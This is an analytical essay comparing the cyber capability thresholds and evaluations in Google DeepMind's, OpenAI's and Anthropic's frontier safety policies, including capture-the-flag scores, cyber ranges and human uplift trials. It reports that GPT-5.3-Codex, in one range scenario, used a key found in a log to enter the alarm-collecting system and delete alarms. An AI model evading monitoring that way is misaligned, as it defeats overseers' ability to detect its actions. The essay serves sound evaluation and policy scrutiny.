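Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, has one critical capability level (CCL) for cyber. A model reaches this level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The framework's glossary has no entry for "uplift", "high impact" or "severe".

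"Sufficient" doesn't set a standard of its own, because uplift is sufficient when it leads to the harm described in the rest of the sentence. Everything therefore depends on the harm, and the phrase about harm has at least two readings. Suppose a severe cyberattack would cause $200 billion in damage, and a model raises the chance of one in a given year from 1% to 1.1%. The expected harm rises by

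0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million a year.

On one reading, the model has reached the CCL because it has added to the expected harm from attacks of severe scale. Almost any useful model would qualify on this reading. On the other reading, the added expected harm must itself be severe, and almost no model would qualify. If severe meant $200 billion, a model could reach the CCL through this one attack only by raising the chance of it from zero to certainty. The word "sufficient" suggests that Google intends a threshold between these two, but the framework contains no figure.

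Google is more definite about the baseline. In a footnote, it defines "additional" harm as harm relative to a world without generative AI, so it can't defend a verdict of "not reached" by arguing that a new model is only slightly more useful to attackers than the previous one. OpenAI's cyber definitions have no equivalent.

The earlier versions were more concrete. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had two cyber levels. A model reached one if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks, meaning attacks on whatever easy targets can be found, against organisations with "a limited security posture". It reached the other if it enabled "an amateur" to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, for example on critical national infrastructure. These terms also have borderline cases, but testers could give people who are clearly amateurs the model and a replica of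 a power company's network, and see how far they get.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) rewrote both levels. The first became the ability to "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on weakly protected organisations. The second no longer mentioned amateurs and became significant help with high-impact attacks, "resulting in overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more", or at least tenfold. A model would meet this threshold if it cut a hacking team's cost of breaking into a bank from $500,000 to $40,000, a factor of 12.5, but not if it cut the cost only to $100,000, a factor of 5. People could argue about which costs to include and which attacks count as high-impact, but a large enough trial could have contradicted a verdict on whether a model met the threshold.

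In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the two levels with the single sentence about expected harm, which it kept in version 3.1. For the new level, it recommended securing the model's weights at roughly RAND's level 2, as it had for both old ones, and then raised this to "2+" in version 3.1.

Google acknowledged in version 2.0 that, under the older wording, it was unclear how far the CCLs would translate into real-world harm. A tenfold fall in the cost of an attack might do little damage if few people wanted to attempt it or if defenders also improved. The new wording addresses this by making harm itself the criterion. However, no test of a model can measure harm directly, whereas outsiders could have checked the older measure.

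The change also left a gap for smaller attacks. A model that automated break-ins at poorly protected organisations would have reached the first cyber level of version 1.0, whatever the total damage. Under version 3.1 it reaches the CCL only if the harm is on a severe scale. In the same version, Google DeepMind added lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for risks of significant but not severe harm. These cover weapons such as biological ones and risks from misaligned models, but not cyber, which has only the alert threshold below the CCL.

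### Anthropic's capability to watch

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic described "Cyber Operations", a capability it kept separate from its thresholds, as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". Anthropic did not define "significantly", "sophisticated" or "extensive". A model that only helped human attackers could fit the wording "enhance or automate", which avoids the doubt about automation in OpenAI's High threshold.

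Anthropic did not tie any required safeguard to this capability, so a model could have fully matched the description without triggering one. It wrote that the exact threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present", partly because defenders might use the same abilities. It promised to consult experts, to test models either before or after release, and to document notable results. It also planned to consider giving different users different levels of access, or releasing strong models in phases, but did not commit to either.

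The same policy was much stricter about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them, Anthropic had to apply its "ASL-3" protections against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it also had to act as though the model had crossed it. That rule could not apply to hacking, because the policy had no cyber threshold.

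Anthropic intended to work out the cyber threshold and safeguards in "a future iteration of this policy". It rewrote the policy completely in February 2026 and had updated it four more times by July, but the last of those updates, version 3.4, still has no row for cyber in its table of thresholds. The row on automated research mentions weapons development as one of several fields in which fast progress could be dangerous, but Anthropic's evaluations for that row cover only AI research for now. The Risk Reports must address at least the threats in the table, so Anthropic may discuss hacking in them but doesn't have to.

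Anthropic's cyber tiers are in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. When Anthropic announced that framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, it did not define the tiers or say how many there are.

Anthropic does, then, have a written system for judging cyber risk. But the Responsible Scaling Policy alone includes no verdict about a cyber threshold for Anthropic to reach, so no hacking test result could contradict one.

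### What each definition leaves blank

An attack involves an attacker, a target, some amount of human help, a chance of success and a cost. A claim that a model makes attacks easier also needs a baseline. The table shows what the cyber definitions contain on each point. An empty cell means the definition doesn't address that point.

| Definition | Who acts | Target | Autonomy | Reliability | Cost | Baseline |
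|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, first route | The model | "Reasonably hardened targets" | Automates operations "end-to-end" | | | "Existing bottlenecks" |
| OpenAI, High, second route | The model | "Operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Automates discovery and exploitation | | | "Existing bottlenecks" |
| OpenAI, Critical, first half | The model, with tools | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | "Without human intervention" | | | |
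| OpenAI, Critical, second half | The model | "Hardened targets" | Needs only "a high level desired goal" | | | |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | | | | | | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | | | "Enhance or automate" | | | |

None of the definitions specifies how often an attack has to succeed. "Automating" attacks need not imply regular success, since spammers automate their work profitably even though almost nobody answers. Whether a low success rate matters depends on what each attempt costs, and the definitions give no figure for that either. Read literally, OpenAI's Critical threshold treats a model that produces an exploit for $50 in computing the same as one that needs $5 million. OpenAI's High threshold accounts for cost indirectly, because if an automated attack costs more than hiring a human team, it is hard to argue that the model has removed a bottleneck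 to carrying out more attacks.

OpenAI's wording is most specific about autonomy. If a person helps partway through, the result clearly doesn't meet the first half of the Critical threshold as it stands. Disputes about human help can therefore often be settled from the wording, unlike disputes about success rates and costs.

OpenAI also doesn't specify the attacker in its cyber thresholds. Its tests aim to bring out the full ability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get from a model. The High threshold for biology identifies that adversary as a novice and explains the term, but the cyber definitions identify nobody. Testers therefore can't tell from them whether to imitate a teenager with a subscription or an intelligence agency with its own tools and a large computing budget.

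Google's definition has the advantage of covering harm that happens in a way nobody foresaw, because it doesn't specify an attacker, a target or a method. For example, a model that gave human hackers enormous help without automating anything could reach Google's CCL. Whether it also reached OpenAI's High threshold would depend on how the word "including" is read.

### Numbers for AI research and biology

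OpenAI and Anthropic are much more exact about other dangers in the same documents. For example, a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves AI if it brings about a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must last for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If a new generation takes ten weeks, the model has not met this test, although people could still argue about what counts as a generation.

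This threshold also contains an "or", so a model can reach it instead by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent", a phrase OpenAI does not explain. Even when a model clearly fails the timing criterion, OpenAI or a critic could argue that it meets this vaguer one.

A model can also reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research in either of two ways. One is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at "competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5". If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for up to $5 billion a year would qualify.

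The other way to meet the threshold is for the rate of AI progress to double, by which Anthropic means fitting two years of progress into one. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, which leaves some room for judgment.

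Anthropic has clarified this wording twice. In February 2026 it wrote of compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could refer to the progress of AI itself or to the productivity of researchers. Five weeks later, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the progress of AI. In July it addressed another unclear case, in which AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level, and decided that this would not cross the threshold. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but each revision removed a reading that the earlier wording had allowed. Its updates in those months did not add a cyber threshold.

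Google has moved in the opposite direction on AI research, as it has on cyber. Its threshold mentioned a threefold speed-up in 2024 and a twofold one in February 2025. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the number, leaving "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The earlier figures were introduced by "e.g.", so they had never been firm limits, whereas the tenfold cost reduction for cyberattacks had been part of the definition.

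AI research may be easier to measure, since a developer knows what it pays its researchers and how long its last model took, but has to guess what criminals can do. This can't be the whole explanation, because thresholds for biological weapons also concern outsiders, and both companies define more of their terms there. OpenAI describes a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic has a threshold for models that can replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, and footnotes define its terms. The "small number" of experts could mean hundreds, for example, and the team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and the potential harm is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.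 Many of these figures are only examples and leave some room for interpretation, but OpenAI's cyber definitions and Anthropic's description of Cyber Operations have no such figures.

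## Verdicts drawn from benchmarks and simulated networks

None of the cyber definitions contains a test score, so a developer needs a further assumption to get from a score to a verdict. For example, if a threshold concerns hardened targets, breaking into 14 of 15 simulated networks would support a verdict of "reached" only if those networks were hardened. Developers state some of these assumptions and leave readers to infer the rest.

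The meaning of a test result also depends on whether the test is easier or harder than the feat in the definition. A model that fails a fair but easy test probably lacks the defined capability, so the failure supports "not reached". Passing the same test shows very little, since a model could score 100% on beginners' puzzles and still be unable to break into a bank. Passing a test harder than the definition requires would show that the model had reached the threshold, but failing it would leave the question open. Most of the cyber tests that developers have reported are easier than the defined feat, so they could support a "not reached" verdict for weak models, but not once models saturated them.

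### Why OpenAI did not rate a score of 76% High

GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI rated neither model High for cyber.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI used professional-level capture-the-flag tasks to test the first skill, a cyber range to test the second, and CVE-Bench to test the third. CVE-Bench is a public benchmark in which a model has to find and exploit real flaws in copies of web applications. OpenAI told the model what to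 achieve but not where the flaw was, and withheld the applications' source code. It scored CVE-Bench by the model's success rate on a single attempt, but counted a capture-the-flag task as solved if at least one of 12 attempts worked.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of OpenAI's mark for "potentially High" capability on both the capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench. OpenAI argued that a pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", was incompatible with the large-scale operations that define High.

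However, the definition of High doesn't mention consistency. OpenAI added that requirement based on its study of past incidents, and in doing so also treated the definition's "or" as an "and". A model that automates finding and exploiting useful flaws, but not whole attacks, meets the framework's wording but fails OpenAI's testing rule. The study only partly justifies this. It shows that the attackers needed all three skills, but not that one tool had to supply them all. A group of experienced intruders who lacked only an exploit writer could get that skill from a model.

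The verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did have outside support. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, found that the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, which was slightly worse than GPT-5. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. However, Irregular did not have time to make full use of a feature that lets the model keep working on very long tasks, so the result may understate the model's ability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model did not reach the High threshold, but recommended harder tests and suggested looking into ways of assessing cyber harm beyond the two routes in the framework.

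In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was now evaluating each new model as though it could reach High. In the same post it described High more loosely than in its framework, as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model can assist an intruder without completing an attack alone, so a simulated network test that counts only complete attacks would be too strict for this looser description.

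### The step from 87% to 90%

OpenAI also kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, again for lack of consistency. It treated the next model in the series, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for cyber as a precaution, the first model to be treated that way. The two models scored about the same on the capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI reported that on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. If OpenAI used the same passing score on CVE-Bench for both models, that score was above 87% and at most 90%.

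Three percentage points is a very small difference on this test. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, for 102 attempts, so GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded about three more times than its predecessor. If the attempts are independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. The CVE-Bench scores therefore don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was consistent in a way that GPT-5.2-Codex was not. Still, any fixed cutoff will separate some nearly equal models, and here the more capable model got the stricter treatment.

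The change on the cyber range was much larger. The table shows how many of the same 15 scenarios each model passed. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials.

| Model | Scenarios passed | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | Not High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | Could not rule out High, treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11 | Treated as High |
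| GPT-5.5 | 14 | Treated as High, below Critical |

Some of the new passes were impressive. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and exploit it. GPT-5.3-Codex did this without help, while earlier models had managed it only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses.

The percentages OpenAI reports for the range are harder to compare because the company keeps adding scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 82% when there were 11 scenarios, but only 60% after OpenAI added four more, all of which the model failed. With a cutoff of 75%, for example, the model would have been above it in one report and below it in the next.

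OpenAI also had to decide which successes to count. One scenario locks the model out if it sets off too many alarms. In early attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that collected the alarms, deleted them and then retrieved the flag. OpenAI called this realistic but unintended, closed the gap and recorded a fail when the model couldn't beat the repaired version. This assumes that a success counts only if the model takes the route the designers intended. That makes sense for measuring a particular skill, but a real intruder would use a key left in a log file, and the definition of High doesn't limit the attacker's route.

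In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did not clearly outperform the models OpenAI had rated below High. On tasks about finding and exploiting flaws, it succeeded 72% of the time, against 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On simulated network attacks, it scored 86%, ahead of GPT-5.2-Codex at 68% but behind GPT-5.2 Thinking at 100%. Irregular ran the older models with different supporting software, which could account for some of the differences. These scores alone would have been little reason to rate only GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

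OpenAI regarded excellent results on all three of its tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, so no score could have obliged it to announce that a model had reached that level. Its reasons were that capture-the-flag tasks follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range lacks active defenders. Without defenders, a model could pass every scenario on the range without showing that it can beat a "reasonably hardened" target. This is a fair objection to the test, and OpenAI stated it openly, including in November, before GPT-5.3-Codex passed.

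OpenAI calls these marks "canary thresholds". Once GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all three, the company no longer felt able to rule out that the model had reached High, so it applied the High safeguards even though the scores did not prove the capability.

A developer can also change its indicative thresholds between models. In biology, for example, OpenAI lowered one from 50% to 30% between the reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and raised another from 80% to 90%. It based the new figures on a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists' judgment. Changes like these may improve a test, but they make it harder to hold a developer to a score it named in advance.

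### How GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below Critical

OpenAI kept the High rating for its next models. GPT-5.4 Thinking was, according to OpenAI, the first general-purpose model to get the High cyber safeguards, although it passed one fewer cyber range scenario than GPT-5.3-Codex. The open question was now whether a model had reached Critical.

GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 range scenarios in April 2026, including the one with the alarms. OpenAI attributed the high pass rate to the model's persistence. It argued that GPT-5.5 could not yet devise and execute novel attack strategies, which the second half of the Critical definition requires, because the model had shown only "limited performance" at finding and exploiting novel vulnerabilities in other tests.

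This argument assumes that a novel strategy needs a novel vulnerability. OpenAI's framework suggests otherwise, because it also lists new ways of controlling compromised machines as an example of novelty. The range could hardly have shown whether the model can devise a novel strategy, since its designers build in a route to the target. Even if the model had scored 15 out of 15, OpenAI could have said that it followed a known kind of route.

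OpenAI relied more heavily on VulnLMP, an internal test in which a model spends days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened programs, including web browsers. GPT-5.5 found credible leads and built parts of exploits, but it did not independently produce a complete chain of exploits or any other result that OpenAI's checks confirmed as Critical. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model was High but not Critical. The test matches the wording of the Critical threshold much more closely than a capture-the-flag puzzle does, so a success would have been strong evidence that the model had reached it. A failure is weaker evidence that it had not, because an attacker with more time or better tools might get further with the model. People also supervised and redirected the work during the test, so if GPT-5.5 had succeeded, OpenAI would have had to decide whether it had done so "without human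 intervention".

In July 2026, OpenAI again placed a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol got further than GPT-5.5 with at least one flaw, turning a crash into a controlled building block for an exploit, but again failed to produce a complete chain. Anyone who had read the April report could have known in advance what OpenAI was looking for. However, OpenAI did not commit to treating one complete chain as enough for Critical, and the word "many" in the definition suggests that it would not be.

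OpenAI had replaced its old, saturated set of capture-the-flag tasks with 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, even with a large computing budget. Sol saturated the new set too, scoring 96.7%. OpenAI used this result only as evidence that Sol met the High threshold. It was right not to infer Critical, because the tasks are public puzzles with known solutions, and Critical requires new exploits for real systems.

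OpenAI's list of tests for GPT-5.6 no longer included the cyber range. OpenAI added three public benchmarks on finding and exploiting flaws, but classed them as "informational" and tied no score on them to the High or Critical threshold. VulnLMP was the only test listed under Critical.

OpenAI ran VulnLMP on Sol but did not rely on separate runs to conclude that Terra and Luna, the two smaller models in the family, were below Critical. It reasoned that they were weaker than Sol on easier tests, such as the capture-the-flag set, so they must be below Critical if Sol was. This is a sound way to compare models if the ranking on those tests also holds for real software, and it doesn't depend on how anyone reads "many" or "hardened".

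The UK AI Security Institute tested Sol on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to attack. Sol finished 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. On another simulated network, which had antivirus software on every machine, Sol never finished but reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. It warned that its networks were simpler and smaller than real ones. The objection about missing defenders is convenient for OpenAI, but the institute, a government tester with no product to sell, makes it too.

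Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with the verdict. In a test on current commercial software and hardware, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, and its findings included serious zero-days in widely used systems. However, Irregular still found Sol weak against hardened targets and at avoiding detection. The 19 successes don't establish whether Sol produced exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, because that depends on what the systems were and how one reads "many".

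OpenAI's statements about High meanwhile became firmer. In February it could not rule out that its best coding model was High. In July it wrote that even Terra and Luna "do reach our High threshold", although Luna scored below GPT-5.5 on the capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI remained cautious about Critical in one respect, acknowledging when it introduced Sol that benchmark thresholds can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. It gave this as one reason for stronger safeguards and a gradual release.

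### How Google DeepMind's alert threshold works

Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first general release, but it reassesses later versions only if they are substantially more capable. A model could therefore cross the critical capability level (CCL) between two assessments. The alert threshold is meant to sit far enough below the CCL to guard against this. For example, if the CCL were at 100 on some scale and models gained up to 20 points between assessments, the alert threshold should be at 80 or lower.

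Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind first runs "early warning evaluations", tests based on specific ways an attacker might use the model. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the response plan usually includes safeguards, but Google may also move the threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still "distant from a CCL".

This rule makes sense because if a closer look shows that a model at 80 on the imaginary scale can do much less than its score suggested, the test was too easy. If the alert then stayed where it was, every later model would set it off and Google would learn nothing new. Google may also lower the threshold if progress is so fast that the buffer has become too small.

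The CCL depends on expected harm and has no score attached, so an outsider can't measure how far a model is from reaching it. Two reviewers could disagree about whether the same result is a warning or a reason to move the warning threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Google DeepMind's alert threshold has become less definite. In the February 2025 version, the company tied a "specific" alert threshold to a set of evaluations. In version 3.1, the threshold "may draw on" test results, expert assessments and other information, so deciding whether a model has reached it can also require judgment.

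A Google alert result has already changed after a framework revision, though in biology rather than cyber. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Google revised its framework in September 2025, and its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not reach the alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about equally well on a virology test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the new framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be true, but the change means that the two models' alert results are not directly comparable.

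### What Google concluded from the Gemini tests

The cyber alert stayed on through three generations of results, while the verdict on the critical capability level (CCL) remained "not reached". An empty cell in the table means there is no figure to compare.

| Model | Hard challenges solved, older set | Whole attacks completed, newer set | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think | 6 of 12 | | Reached | Not reached |
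| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | | Reached | Not reached |

The older set tests separate skills that attackers need, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw or staying hidden. Google chose the skills by working out what a representative set of cyberattacks would require. Separately, to help interpret the results, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might come to automate. The newer set simulates whole attacks, in which the model must complete several stages in a row. Google makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Cybersecurity experts then review the results and decide whether the model has reached the CCL.

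Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven hard challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google DeepMind counted those two because its experts judged that the model could probably have solved them as intended and that the shortcuts made them only slightly easier. Counting them was the more cautious choice. OpenAI made the opposite choice when GPT-5.3-Codex deleted the alarms. If Google had followed OpenAI's practice of repairing the test and trying again, the score might have been from 9 to 11.

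Google based its verdict on the newer set, writing that the preliminary result of 0 out of 13 confirmed that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL. This relies on an unstated assumption that a model has to complete an attack alone before it can give attackers enough help to matter. But the CCL is about uplift, and a model can give a lot of uplift without completing an attack. If an attack had ten stages that cost $50,000 each, a model that did nine of them for almost nothing but always failed the tenth would score zero on the newer set. It would also cut the attacker's cost from $500,000 to about $50,000, the tenfold reduction that counted as reaching the CCL under the framework's previous version.

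Gemini 3 Pro was not necessarily such a model. Outside testers found that it worked faster than people on some well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones, which fits Google's verdict. Google had also begun building the newer set because it expected the older one to become too easy, not simply because a model had done well on it. Still, a model would score 0 out of 13 whether it failed at the first stage or the last, so the number of stages completed would be more informative.

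The rule that experts decide also means that even a score of 13 out of 13 would not automatically put a model at the CCL. Google could reasonably argue that the CCL is about harm, and that a simulated attack harms nobody. It has a formal category for doubtful cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and promises to apply safeguards to any model it puts there. It did not put Gemini 3 Pro in that category for cyber, although it kept some safeguards in place because of the alert.

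Less detail is available for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), in the passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, gives the same verdict as for Gemini 3 Pro. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticizes Google for offering only a quick summary of its framework tests. Without the number of whole attacks the model completed, readers can't tell whether it was closer to the CCL than Gemini 3 Pro had been in November.

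### Anthropic's scores without a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require a cyber verdict, so the company can report a score without saying whether it crosses a threshold. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, credited Anthropic with detailed, quantitative cyber results. The results covered capture-the-flag tasks, including 15 on attacking web applications, 22 on cryptography and 9 on exploiting software.

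When an OpenAI model passes the company's marks, OpenAI loses a reason for saying "not reached" and has to find another test or change its verdict. Anthropic wouldn't face that choice if a Claude model solved every capture-the-flag task, because under its policy it has no verdict to change.

This spares Anthropic some of the strained reasoning that thresholds produce. It can report that a model has become better at hacking without having to argue that a success doesn't count because the defenders were missing or the route was unintended. But a reader who knows a model's score can't predict from the policy what Anthropic will do. The company may restrict a model it considers dangerous, or release one with a perfect score.

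## Uplift: trials with people and expert judgment

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold requires "sufficient uplift", and OpenAI describes its High thresholds in general as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with the model and without it, so testing the model alone gives only indirect evidence of whether it meets either standard.

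An uplift trial measures that difference directly. Researchers recruit people, sort them by skill and randomly choose who in each group gets the model. Everyone then attempts the same attacks under the same time limit, and the researchers compare success rates, times or costs. If 20% of the people without the model break into a practice network and 38% of those with it do, the uplift is 18 percentage points.

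The comparison can mislead without random assignment. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did much better with AI, and less-skilled teams did worse. But the organiser, Hack The Box, did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so strong teams that had already built good AI tools might have beaten the others even without them.

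### What the trials found

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial that Meta ran on its model Llama 3 405B. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour attacking a practice system with only search engines to help. They then spent an hour attacking a different system of similar difficulty with both search engines and the model. Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

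Everyone used the model second, so the novices' gain might have come from practice. The volunteers may also have felt more rushed in the second hour, which would have hidden some of the model's benefit. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their trial could detect only large effects, yet they call the uplift "negligible". The data don't support that word, since a 22% gain would matter if it were real. Meta's main paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports "insignificant uplift", which could mean either that the effect was small or that it wasn't statistically significant. Statistical significance depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the effect, so a large effect can be insignificant in a small trial and a trivial one significant in a big enough trial.

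Meta's newer models are far stronger. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 evaluation report* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, met the company's high-risk threshold for cybersecurity.

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a better-designed trial from RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a complete attack. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. The effects on chain completion were generally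 not statistically significant.

Novices who finished a challenge worked 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. Comparing only the people who finished may understate the benefit, because some weaker novices who would otherwise have given up could have finished slowly with AI's help. AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each chain, so it may have worked mainly by getting them started.

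The models' safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. Google DeepMind defines its capability levels by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", so a trial with safeguards on may underestimate the uplift relevant to whether a model has reached a level.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) also found that novices gained most. The researchers observed 24 novices and 24 experts for 109 hours as they did reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works without its source code. With AI, novices understood programs about twice as fast, roughly matching the experts, who gained almost nothing. But reverse engineering is only one part of an attack, and defenders do it too.

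RAND's trial was out of date within a month of publication. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6 through Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands by itself. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the original trial had eight hours and mostly failed the hard challenges. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

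The retest had no control group, but the original trial serves as one because almost nobody had completed the harder chains without AI. Once an agent does nearly all the work, novices and experts will get much the same result from it. A trial with people then adds little to a test of the model alone, except to show how rarely people succeed without AI.

### How large an effect counts

More participants would have made RAND's results more precise. Suppose that 38% of 40 novices with AI had finished, compared with 20% of 40 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −2 to 38 percentage points, so the trial couldn't rule out that AI made no difference. With 400 people in each group and the same completion rates, the interval would narrow to about 12 to 24 points.

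Nobody could then reasonably doubt that the model helped novices, but a developer could still call the uplift insufficient, because none of the three companies' cyber definitions now specifies how large the effect must be or how to express it. An 18-point rise could take success from 2% to 20%, a tenfold increase, or from 70% to 88%, an increase of about a quarter. The first case is much more alarming if uplift is expressed as a ratio, but the two are equivalent in percentage points.

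A gain for novices may also matter less than a smaller gain for experts if only experts can attempt attacks that do severe damage, or it may matter more because there are far more novices. Determining which gain matters more requires the expected-harm calculation, which relies on guesses about how many people attack and how much damage they do. Uplift trials don't measure the number of attackers or the damage.

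RAND's speed result would have been easier to interpret under Google's older requirement of a tenfold cost reduction. If cost falls in proportion to time, a 2.2-fold speed-up reduces cost only 2.2-fold, which is clearly too little to meet that requirement.

A verdict of "not reached" under a threshold based on uplift would still be hard to defend if novices went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding at attacks that everyone accepted as severe. RAND's retest shows a change of that size, but on practice systems that nobody was defending. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, which would make them more realistic but also more expensive, and the results would depend on how good the defenders are.

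### Which baseline to use

The size of an effect also depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours with the tools of 2021, 25 hours with last year's best model and 20 hours with the new one. The new model makes the attack five times as fast as it was with the 2021 tools, but only 1.25 times as fast as it was with last year's model.

Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI, which is roughly the condition of the control groups in the Meta and RAND trials. But when it later decides whether the remaining risk of releasing a model is acceptable, it may consider whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. A competitor's release can therefore change what Google has to do about a model that has reached the threshold, but not whether the model has reached it.

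OpenAI uses a "net new" test to decide which kinds of risk to track. A risk passes if people could not cause the harm at that scale or for that cost with existing tools, such as those "available as of 2021," and no frontier AI. The test justifies having a cybersecurity category, but it doesn't set the baseline for judging whether a particular model has reached High. OpenAI repeats the 2021 baseline in its High threshold for biology but not in the one for cyber.

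In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and adds up scores for four things, including how easily an attacker could discover the jailbreak. Another is "capability gain", meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. If the gain is zero, the whole rating is zero.

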